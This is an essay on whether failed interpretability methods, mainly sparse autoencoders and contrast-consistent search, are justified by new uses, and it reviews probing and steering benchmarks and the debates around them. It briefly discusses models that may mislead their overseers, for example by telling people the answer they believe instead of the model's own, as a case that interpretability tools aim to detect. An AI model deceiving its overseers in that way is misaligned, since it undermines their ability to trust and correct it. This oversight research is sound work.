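# Repurposing a failed alignment method: when a new use answers a refutation

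## Sparse autoencoders, contrast-consistent search and the results against them

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it develops methods for training a model, reading its internal state or changing its behaviour. A new method usually has a headline aim, the main task for which its proponents promote it and on which other researchers later test it. When a method does badly at its headline aim, its defenders often reply that it is still valuable because it is good at another task. Recommending a method for a different task after such a failure is called repurposing.

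A reply of this form can be right, because a poor result at A is evidence about B only if its cause would also interfere at B. The causes of a failure therefore matter as much as its size, and researchers often disagree about them.

Two methods for reading language models' internals show this pattern. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly at detecting and steering concepts that researchers had named in advance. Their defenders now recommend them for generating hypotheses about data, comparing models and auditing models for hidden faults. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was meant to find out what a model believes. It turned out not to isolate belief, but parts of it are still in use.

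### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. These contain a lot of information about the text, such as whether a word is a noun, whom a pronoun refers to, or whether the user wants help with something dangerous. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these networks, often treat a concept as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that shows up more strongly when the concept is present.

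The standard tool for finding one such direction is a linear probe. The researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations. A simple classifier then learns one weight for each number in an activation. For an activation x, it computes the score w · x + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and a high score means the property is probably present. A probe that uses all the numbers is called a dense probe. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing, which shifts the output, for instance toward a certain topic. Both methods require the researcher to know beforehand which concept to look for.

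An SAE promised to remove that requirement. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x, written x̂, by adding up directions from a dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in z. One entry in the dictionary is a latent. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, set out for newcomers, training lowers a loss with two parts:

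L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x̂ − x‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the rebuilt activation and the real one. The term λ‖z‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the entries in z and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero. Other versions keep only the k largest entries, or penalise the number of nonzero entries instead of their size. The reasoning behind all of them is that a large body of text contains many concepts, while any single sentence contains only a few.

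An invented example shows how the penalty works. Suppose each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has five latents, and λ is 0.1. For one token in a question about mixing bleach, the activation is (1.2, 2.9, 1.6). The table gives two ways to split it into latents.

| Latent | Direction | Three-latent split | Two-latent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | 2.9 | 0 |
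| Past tense | (0, 0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Request for instructions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Household chemicals | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 2 |
| Rebuilt activation | | (1.2, 2.9, 1.6) | (1.2, 2.8, 1.6) |
| Reconstruction error | | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sum of entries | | 5.7 | 4 |
| Loss | | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The split into two latents reconstructs the activation slightly less accurately but has a lower loss, so training favours it. It also happens to be the split a person would find informative. Real dictionaries are far larger. Those in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, have from about 16,000 to about a million latents.

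Researchers add the labels in the table's left-hand column after training. To label a latent, they collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a person, or more often another language model, what those texts have in common. These labels can be wrong, which becomes important below.

SAEs became popular after researchers found latents with clear labels. The best-known example, which Peng and colleagues recount, is a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that Anthropic found in one of its models and amplified to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later listed three hopes that researchers had held for SAEs, in an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied to the forum LessWrong. The first was to find "unknown unknowns", things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. The second was that SAEs would represent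 concepts crisply, so that a latent is active exactly when its concept is present. The third was, ideally, a complete decomposition, in which the latents together account for everything in the activations. Nanda added that finding unknown unknowns remained promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and that his team had tested the other two hopes.

### Detecting a concept named in advance

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team published that test in a March 2025 post. They wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an edge, so they chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Generalisation was the difficulty, because a probe can score well on prompts like those it has seen by relying on accidental patterns, then fail on new kinds of prompt. The team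 expected a probe built on a few clean latents to be less prone to this than a dense probe, which has many more numbers in which to find such patterns.

The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing refusals, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. It included some harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, and some harmful-looking prompts made innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set, which tested whether the probes generalised, drew on other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent rewordings absent from training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

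The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random example with the property a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. A sparse probe with about twenty latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted the reverse. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. If anything, the comparison favoured the dense probe, because the team had first used SAE latents to remove accidental patterns from the training data.

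Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and guessed that a mixture of them was at work. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Its latents may also capture accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. These explanations have different consequences for repurposing. If harmful intent is a messy human category, the failure is weak evidence about how well SAEs would find concepts that nobody has named. But if the SAE missed some concepts, it would be worse at that task too, because a search through its dictionary cannot find a concept that is not there.

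Direct evidence shows that some information is lost in the SAE. The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. In training, the score fell by about 0.001 for both the Gemma Scope SAEs and the ones trained further on chat. Out of distribution, it fell by 0.048 for the Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 for the ones trained further. These probes could use every number in the rebuilt activations, so the restriction to a few latents cannot explain this loss.

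One task on one model is weak evidence, and Smith and colleagues treated it that way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations.

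Someone who tries a dozen SAE probes on many datasets and reports whichever did best on the test data will find some wins that are pure luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a design they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagined a practitioner who has a set of classifiers, picks the best one on validation data and only then looks at its test score. They ran this procedure once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures how much adding SAE probes improves the practitioner's results.

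With plentiful and balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance went slightly down. That was no great surprise, because a rebuilt activation contains less information than the original. The more telling results came from four difficult conditions in which the researchers thought that a vocabulary of clean concepts might make up for the loss:

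- scarce data, with as few as two training examples;
- unbalanced classes, with the "yes" examples making up anything from 5% to 95% of the data;
- noisy labels, with up to half of them flipped;
- covariate shift, in which the test examples differ in kind from the training examples.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. With noisy labels or covariate shift, performance on the validation data doesn't indicate performance on the test data, so in those two cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

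The most instructive case in the covariate-shift tests came from a dataset for detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, classified the sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it responded to the English phrase but not the French one. The label was accurate for the texts used to produce it but misleading for others. Anyone who uses SAEs to discover concepts will rely on labels like this one, usually without a second dataset to expose the problem.

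Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a 2024 report by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. That study used one dataset and took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token's values. When they applied that procedure to 60 of their own datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a comparable ability to draw on the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, write that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results repeatedly faded once they had tried hard enough to find a strong baseline.

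A third comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each task. In detection, an ordinary linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.940. An even simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it, reached 0.942. The SAE scored 0.695 when Wu and colleagues used the latent whose existing label matched the concept. When they used labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose to 0.917, which suggests that much of the SAE's shortfall came from how the latent was chosen.

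That last step recovers about nine-tenths of the gap. So for most of these concepts, the dictionary did contain a usable latent, but the label led people to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues caution that poor labels lower the SAE's results. This is a weak defence of SAEs for detection, since someone who has labelled examples can train a linear probe on them directly and do slightly better. But it matters for other uses, such as searching for unnamed concepts. That search depends on both the latents and the labels, and this result suggests that the labels were the weaker of the two.

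### Whether these tests were fair to the method

Marks objected to how DeepMind framed its result. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly and completely into concepts people can understand, he would not expect a sparse probe on its latents to generalise much better than a dense one. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the problem is not specific to SAEs.

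A reader of the *Takeaways* post explained how even an ideal SAE could do worse than a dense probe in the 113-dataset test. The test uses the same layer of the model for every task, and some concepts may have no clear direction at that layer. Some may have none at any layer. For example, a model probably doesn't store whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first. Other concepts may combine too many basic ones for a probe with a limited number of latents to capture. In all these cases, a dense probe can still get a decent answer by combining many weak signals.

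Nanda's answer to Marks was partly practical. People care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have been content if SAEs had done only slightly worse than probes. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor. He also said that he had changed his view because of several failed applications and a growing list of known defects, such as missing features, and not just because of this experiment.

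Marks's point about sparse probes seems right, and it weakens any argument that the probing results alone show SAE latents to be meaningless. But it does not apply to the dense probes on DeepMind's rebuilt activations. An ideal SAE would rebuild activations without loss, and those probes show that the actual SAEs lost something relevant to the task. That result weakens the hope for a complete decomposition even if one sets the sparse probes aside.

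### Steering toward a named concept

Steering was the other half of the main aim, and the gap there was wider. In AxBench, a model receives an instruction, such as a request for travel advice, while the method under test pushes it to bring in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into incoherent text.

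On this scale, which has a maximum of 2, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept scored 0.894, while steering with an SAE scored 0.165. Training the model further on responses that contain the concept (fine-tuning) also scored higher than SAE steering.

Peng and colleagues suggest that prompting likely does so well because developers train these models at great expense to follow instructions, and including a topic on request is an easy instruction. This advantage doesn't weaken the result, because anyone who wants a model to talk about a named topic can also write a prompt. The objection that the comparison is unfair would be stronger for behaviour that a prompt cannot reliably produce, which AxBench does not single out.

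### Newer architectures and the results of 2026

Researchers keep proposing better SAE designs, so these failures might have been limited to early versions. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this with eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual SAEs. No design from 2026 appears to have overturned the detection results.

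In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the results against SAE steering. They kept the existing Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the labels. They took posts from eleven forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags, as well as latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also set the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one value for all. With labels from several forums, SAE steering matched the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still scored below prompting. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when only the rating for including the concept was counted.

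This is good evidence that the original AxBench figure understated what SAE latents can do. Like the detection result, it suggests that the labels caused much of the poor performance. Two features of the design limit how far it restores the headline aim. First, the LoRA figure comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts and the SAE figure from Jørgensen and Hansen's. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have done so as well. Second, and more importantly, the procedure keeps only concepts that have a well-matched latent, and a user who needs a particular concept can't select concepts this way. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in a product. Their paper does not challenge the probing results.

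Other work from 2026 is discouraging for the hope of a complete decomposition. Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) got round this by testing SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The February 2026 preprint reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The ICML version reports that three of four current designs recover between 7% and 9%, while capturing about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently rebuild its input fairly well from directions that are mostly not the ones that produced it. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so the percentages may not carry over. But the result weakens the case for treating good reconstruction as a sign that the latents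 are the right ones.

All the negative results on real models come from small open models of at most nine billion parameters. These experiments leave open whether SAEs on much larger models would compare better with simple baselines.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) failed less because a simpler method beat it than because it could find the wrong thing. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, as a way to learn what a language model believes, regardless of what it says, without labelling any statements as true or false. That would be valuable when a model has reason to mislead, or knows the answer to a question that no human can check. The method starts from contrast pairs, such as the same question answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". Only one of the two answers can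 be true, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that confidently classifies one as true and the other as false. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that the search can settle on features other than knowledge, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt, so a direction that meets all of CCS's criteria may reveal nothing about what the model itself believes.

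## The case that the method has found its proper use

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but its users still know what they want to find, namely whether the model takes a statement to be true. An SAE can be used without knowing what to look for. Some defenders of SAEs argue that this open-ended search is the method's proper use, and that SAEs did badly at detection and steering because better tools for those jobs already existed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that revises their preprint of June 2025.

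### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection, steering and unlearning (making a model forget a subject), the concept is an input, which the researcher names first and then acts on. In other tasks, the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wants as output a list of concepts that may answer it. The table applies this distinction to the results they discuss.

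| Task | Example | Role of the concept | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this the name of a basketball player? | Input | Worse than linear probes |
| Steering | Make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge | Input | Worse than prompting and fine-tuning |
| Unlearning | Remove knowledge related to biosecurity | Input | Negative |
| Hypothesis generation | What predicts clicks on a headline? | Output | Better than the alternatives tested |
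| Explaining a model's output | What does the model represent while adding two numbers? | Output | New findings, supported by interventions |

The hypothesis-generation result comes from earlier work by the same five researchers. The last row refers to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE. In one case, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, a latent for "rabbit" and another for words rhyming with "it" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The model had apparently planned its rhyme, which few people would have thought to train a probe to detect. Lindsey and colleagues supported this reading with experiments that intervened on the model's internal state.

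In a footnote to the ICML version, Peng and colleagues explain that a concept is "unknown" if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the answer to their question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. Concepts that people have no word for would be much harder to find, and the argument doesn't depend on SAEs finding any.

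Peng and colleagues give two main reasons for expecting SAEs to do better when the concept is an output. First, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage in detection. Second, the methods that beat them are poorly suited to listing candidate concepts. A probe requires labelled examples of a concept and a steering prompt requires its name, so a researcher can't use either until somebody has thought of the concept.

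They add that a latent's errors matter less in discovery. Once a researcher has a hypothesis in words, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks", a person or a language model can mark which headlines are about protests. The researcher can then test the hypothesis on those marks without using the latent, so the test is unaffected even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines. In detection and steering, the user relies on the latent itself, so its errors affect the result.

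### How much the reasons explain

An SAE computes its reconstruction x̂ from the activation x and nothing else, so x̂ can't reveal more than x about whether a concept c is present. Information theory expresses this as

I(c; x̂) ≤ I(c; x)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The same inequality holds for the latents. It limits the best classifier that anyone could build, but researchers rarely have enough data to build that one. A summary contains less information than the full document, and a reader with ten minutes may still learn more from the summary. The inequality alone could not rule out a similar advantage for SAEs. It took Kantamneni and colleagues' tests with scarce data to do that.

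The inequality also applies to concepts that nobody has named, so the first reason helps explain why SAEs lose to probes but doesn't suggest that SAEs would be good at discovery. Only the second reason supports that, and it is mostly a comparison with the other methods available. It would no longer be persuasive if somebody built a simpler method that lists candidates equally well.

The argument about checking is stronger, though it covers only false hypotheses, not missed ones. Suppose that twenty features of headlines really affect clicks. The dictionary has latents for eight of them, and six of those have accurate labels. When the researcher tests all eight labels against the headlines, the two inaccurate ones fail. The researcher reports six true hypotheses and no false ones, a useful result for a social scientist. But the list omits fourteen real features, and nothing in the procedure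 reveals this. Those omissions would matter a great deal to someone searching a model for dangerous tendencies. The AxBench result on poor labels and Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs recover few of the true features in artificial data both suggest that such omissions are common.

### Results that do not fit

The clearest exception comes from the same studies that reported the failures in detection. While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and one of the best was a latent for question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

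This was a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, since nobody had asked about question marks. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also spot such accidental patterns and detect poor data quality. One of those methods, as Smith and colleagues describe it, was to train an ordinary linear probe, run it over a large general body of text and read the highest-scoring passages. A researcher can therefore use a probe to find an unnamed concept, as long as there are labels for the outcome. An SAE may still have the advantage when several patterns are present, because a single probe blends them into one direction while a dictionary can list them separately. Peng and colleagues cite Kantamneni's paper as evidence about known concepts and omit this result from their summary of it.

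Other work falls on both sides of the line. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, wanted to know whether a model represents its own ignorance. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent, they then calculated a separation score:

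s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

The researchers scored each latent on four types of entity and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. This ruled out latents that worked only for films, for example. The one they found in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, responded to both invented players and invented songs. When they amplified it, the chat version of the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying it could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born.

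The researchers supplied the contrast between known and unknown entities, so the concept was an input. They discovered that the model had a direction for it, and that the direction worked across very different subjects. Then they steered with it, acting on a known concept. This is useful science, but the distinction doesn't determine whether it counts as a success of the first kind or the second. The steering test also doesn't show that an SAE was necessary. It compared the chosen latent with ten random ones, and the same labelled entities would have been enough to train a probe.

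### The change between the preprint and the ICML paper

The preprint was titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The ICML title, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, omits the advice about known concepts. Other changes also soften the position. The preprint's abstract said that the distinction "cleanly" separates the negative results from the positive ones, and the new abstract drops that word. The preprint called SAEs "powerful" tools for discovery, and the ICML version calls them "especially powerful", which allows that they may be good at other things too.

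Peng and colleagues still write in the abstract that the distinction separates the existing negative results from the positive ones, but in the body of the paper they now say that results on known concepts are increasingly positive. They cite Cywiński and Deja, who used SAEs to remove concepts from an image generator, and Arad and colleagues, who found that SAEs steer well if the user picks the right latents. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues at the company Goodfire, who worked on detecting personal information and were drawn to SAEs partly by their low cost. These examples are hard to reconcile with the abstract. So is the work of Jørgensen and Hansen, whose better labels brought SAE steering close to fine-tuning, although their procedure is partly discovery because it starts from the concepts that the dictionary happens to contain.

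A new section on alternative views addresses two objections. Some researchers may think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery is no reason to put more work into SAEs. Peng and colleagues reply with a long list of open questions in other fields, such as what information judges use in bail decisions or which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare. Others may think the distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones is too strong. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may turn out to be useful for both.

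The concession makes the paper more accurate and its claim harder to test. A good result in steering would have counted against the preprint's title, but it is compatible with the ICML version. The remaining claim is that SAEs compare more favorably with other methods in discovery than in detection and steering. Researchers can test that only by comparing SAEs with strong alternatives on discovery tasks.

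### Marks's objection to the probing test

Marks offers a different defense of SAEs. He thinks sparse probing doesn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations, so he reads DeepMind's result as evidence against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Smith and colleagues conceded part of the point in their post, writing that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

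Another commenter on the post explained how this could happen. The model might have no concept that matches what people mean by harmful intent, but have a similar one of its own, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". A good SAE would find the model's concept, while a linear probe trained on human labels would find the best approximation to the human one and so do better on a test that uses human labels. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on something that depends on the model's own concepts, such as predicting whether it will refuse a request. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment comes fairly close to this, because their labels recorded what the model could recall. It would be better evidence for the commenter's idea if it had compared the latents with a dense probe on the same labels.

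Marks thinks probing experiments are a fair test when a person reads the labels of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had tried this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, in a setting where it could succeed by relying on gender instead. A person then reviewed the latents that the classifier depended on and switched off those related to gender. Unlike an ordinary probe for gender, SHIFT needed no data in which gender and profession varied separately.

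SHIFT doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' distinction well. Gender is a known concept, and removing it from a classifier means acting on it. Yet an SAE can still help, because the user can name the concept but has no labelled examples that isolate it. This suggests that the availability of labels matters more than whether the concept is known. SAEs did badly at detection and steering because the competing methods had labelled examples or a prompt. Where neither will work, SAEs may be useful even for concepts that everyone can name.

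Marks estimated that perhaps only 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thinks most of it comes from cases of this kind, where people need to oversee what a model is thinking but no data isolates the thought. One of his examples is a model that tells people the answer they believe is correct instead of the one it believes itself. The two can be hard to tell apart with data, because they agree whenever the people are right. If he is right, advice to use SAEs only for discovery would steer researchers away from the more valuable use.

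The evidence for that use is still thin. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. This showed that the task was easier than he had thought and made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead. Marks's later post *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that an insight gains support when someone uses it to solve a problem that nobody else can. SHIFT has yet to meet that standard on a realistic task. The post's sequel, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, advises using standard machine learning for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour.

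Marks holds SAEs to a lower standard than many of their early supporters did. He is content to regard them as "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's internal mechanisms. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without labels, and people find them useful without believing that the groups are the true ones. Marks contrasts this with "enumerative safety", the hope of making a model safe by listing everything it represents, which requires a complete and accurate dictionary. He thinks that people who valued SAEs for that reason should now think much less of them. He expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

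### What followed from the distinction

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results it explains. With so few results, other rules would sort them equally well. One such rule is that SAEs look good wherever nobody has yet tried hard to find a better alternative, a pattern Subhash and Josh had described in their own probing work. This rule would also account for the table. SAEs failed at detection and steering because other methods did better, whereas Peng and colleagues mention no competing method for Lindsey and colleagues' findings. The two explanations predict different results once someone builds a strong competitor for discovery, because SAEs should keep their advantage there only if it is real.

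*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check. The task was to describe how two language models behave differently, without knowing what differences to expect, so the concepts were clearly outputs. The paper compares an SAE method with a pipeline that asks a language model to note the differences between pairs of responses, groups similar notes and summarises each group. On new prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The pipeline's descriptions were also more general, while the SAE method's tended to concern particular words and symbols.

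The SAE matched a pipeline of prompts on this task, which is better than SAEs did in detection or steering, so the result is consistent with the comparative claim in the ICML version. But it undermines the second reason for that claim, at least for this task, because the prompts listed unknown concepts as well as the SAE did. Peng and colleagues had not ruled out that prompts could produce a list. They had used prompting as a baseline in their own work on hypothesis generation, and the SAE did better. Whether SAEs have an advantage therefore seems to depend on the discovery task and on how much effort goes into the alternative, which is closer to what we would expect if the rival explanation were right.

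Other work since the preprint shows that people still find SAEs useful for discovery, but gives less evidence about whether they need them. The ICML paper cites an October 2025 study by Movva and colleagues of the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots. The study found that raters often favoured toxic responses and marked down those that emphasised environmental sustainability. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to images, including a case study in ecology, and similarly contrasts confirming known concepts with discovering new ones.

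*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an experiment on the harder question of whether an SAE can pick up a concept that was absent from its training data. The researchers trained SAEs on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, but left out the photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. The results suggested that SAEs can learn, or at least detect, a concept absent from their training data. However, the researchers put the tench photographs back when they chose which latents to examine, so they already knew what they were looking for. A scientist searching photographs for an unknown species would not have that help.

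### Whether this is repurposing at all

Discovery was one of the original hopes for SAEs, and the first in Nanda's list. The method's design also suggests this aim, since someone who only wanted to detect concepts they could already name would have little reason to train a large dictionary without labels. In March 2025, three months before the preprint, Nanda said that most of the impressive applications were in hypothesis generation and discovery. To that extent, Peng and colleagues recommend that researchers keep one of the method's original aims and give up the others.

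The object of discovery has changed, though. The early hope was to find unexpected things inside a model. In hypothesis generation, researchers use a model's representations to learn about headlines or speeches in Congress, regardless of how the model uses those representations. Smith and colleagues noticed the same shift in their own work, where SAEs had been as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models. They pointed out that an SAE on a small model can expose flaws in data meant for training a probe on a larger one. Peng and colleagues cover both kinds of use, but only the search for unexpected things in models continues the original programme. Using SAEs to study clicks, medical records or bail hearings fully repurposes the method, and success there is weak evidence that it can reveal what is hidden inside a model.

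## The case that repurposing protects a reputation

A sceptic can accept that SAEs help people study headlines or medical records and still distrust how the recommendation to use them this way came about. Supporters promoted the method for several purposes, it did badly at the ones researchers tested hardest, and then the emphasis shifted to another. On this view, repurposing mainly protects the reputations of a method and its backers from results that should have damaged both.

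None of the best-known critics of interpretability seems to have made this charge in print about SAEs or CCS, but they have published complaints that the field oversells its results, judges itself leniently and pursues too many goals at once. The full charge is an inference from those complaints. It is also partly a claim about motives, and poor results are weak evidence of motives.

### How the argument runs

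By the time a method fails at its main aim, other researchers have built competing methods and compared them carefully. Nobody has yet done this for the new use, so success there is easier to claim, whether or not the claim is true. In one project by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs looked promising for three further uses until the team matched the SAEs' results with simple methods. If the team had stopped earlier, they could have announced all three as successes.

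Nanda made a similar point in his exchange with Marks. He thought the few successes of SAEs were niche and contrived, or limited to discovery, and that good uses for an excellent method should not be so hard to find.

The sceptic also argues that the surviving claim is smaller than the one that attracted people to the method. Suppose a funder values a method by multiplying the worth of each possible use by the chance that it works, then adding up the results. The numbers here are invented.

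| Use | Worth if it works | Chance before testing | Expected worth before testing | Expected worth after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 | 60% | 30 | 0 |
| Steering | 30 | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| Discovery | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 55 | 10 |

A defender who says the method is still valuable for discovery is right, but the 55 already included that value, because discovery inside models was among the original hopes for SAEs. The last 10 may be too generous, since a dictionary that lacks the concepts needed for detection may lack others too. Only a use the funder had not counted could make up for the loss. Uses in social science do add value, because few AI safety researchers had counted them, but they add it mostly to social science.

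The most serious worry is that no result could count against the method. If its defenders would recommend it whether the results were good or bad, a listener can learn nothing about the results from their recommendation. Peng and colleagues suggest uses in model explanation, fairness, auditing, safety, and the social and health sciences, so if the method failed in one of these fields, its defenders could still recommend it for the others.

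This worry applies to the general claim that SAEs are useful for something, which nobody can test against every possible task, but not to a claim about one task. If someone says that SAEs suggest better hypotheses about headlines than prompting does, an experiment can prove them wrong. Defenders can also say in advance what would change their minds. In the discussion of *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, one participant suggested that if nobody has applied an elegant framework in any domain after a reasonable time, its elegance is no strong reason to expect that somebody will. This standard is lenient, because one successful application in any field would satisfy it, but a method can still fail it.

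### What the critics have argued

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has come closest to questioning motives. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would achieve, each with a probability. The paper appeared later that month, and he scored it against them in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*. His first prediction, at 99%, was that people would look at the inputs that activate latents and judge whether they seemed coherent. His sixth was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour competitively with other methods. By his count, the paper did the first three things and none of the other seven.

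For each prediction with probability p, Casper gave the paper 1 − p points if it did the thing and −p points if it did not. The total was −0.74, which he took as a sign that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. With three successes, the formula reduces to

score = 3 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) = −0.74

so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He had expected fewer than four of the ten achievements and got three. That is a small shortfall, and everything he had thought more likely than not did happen. His complaint is stronger when it concerns which achievements were missing, because they included the ones that required SAEs to compete with other methods. On the prediction market Manifold, users bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve eight or more of the ten by late May 2025, and the question resolved to "no".

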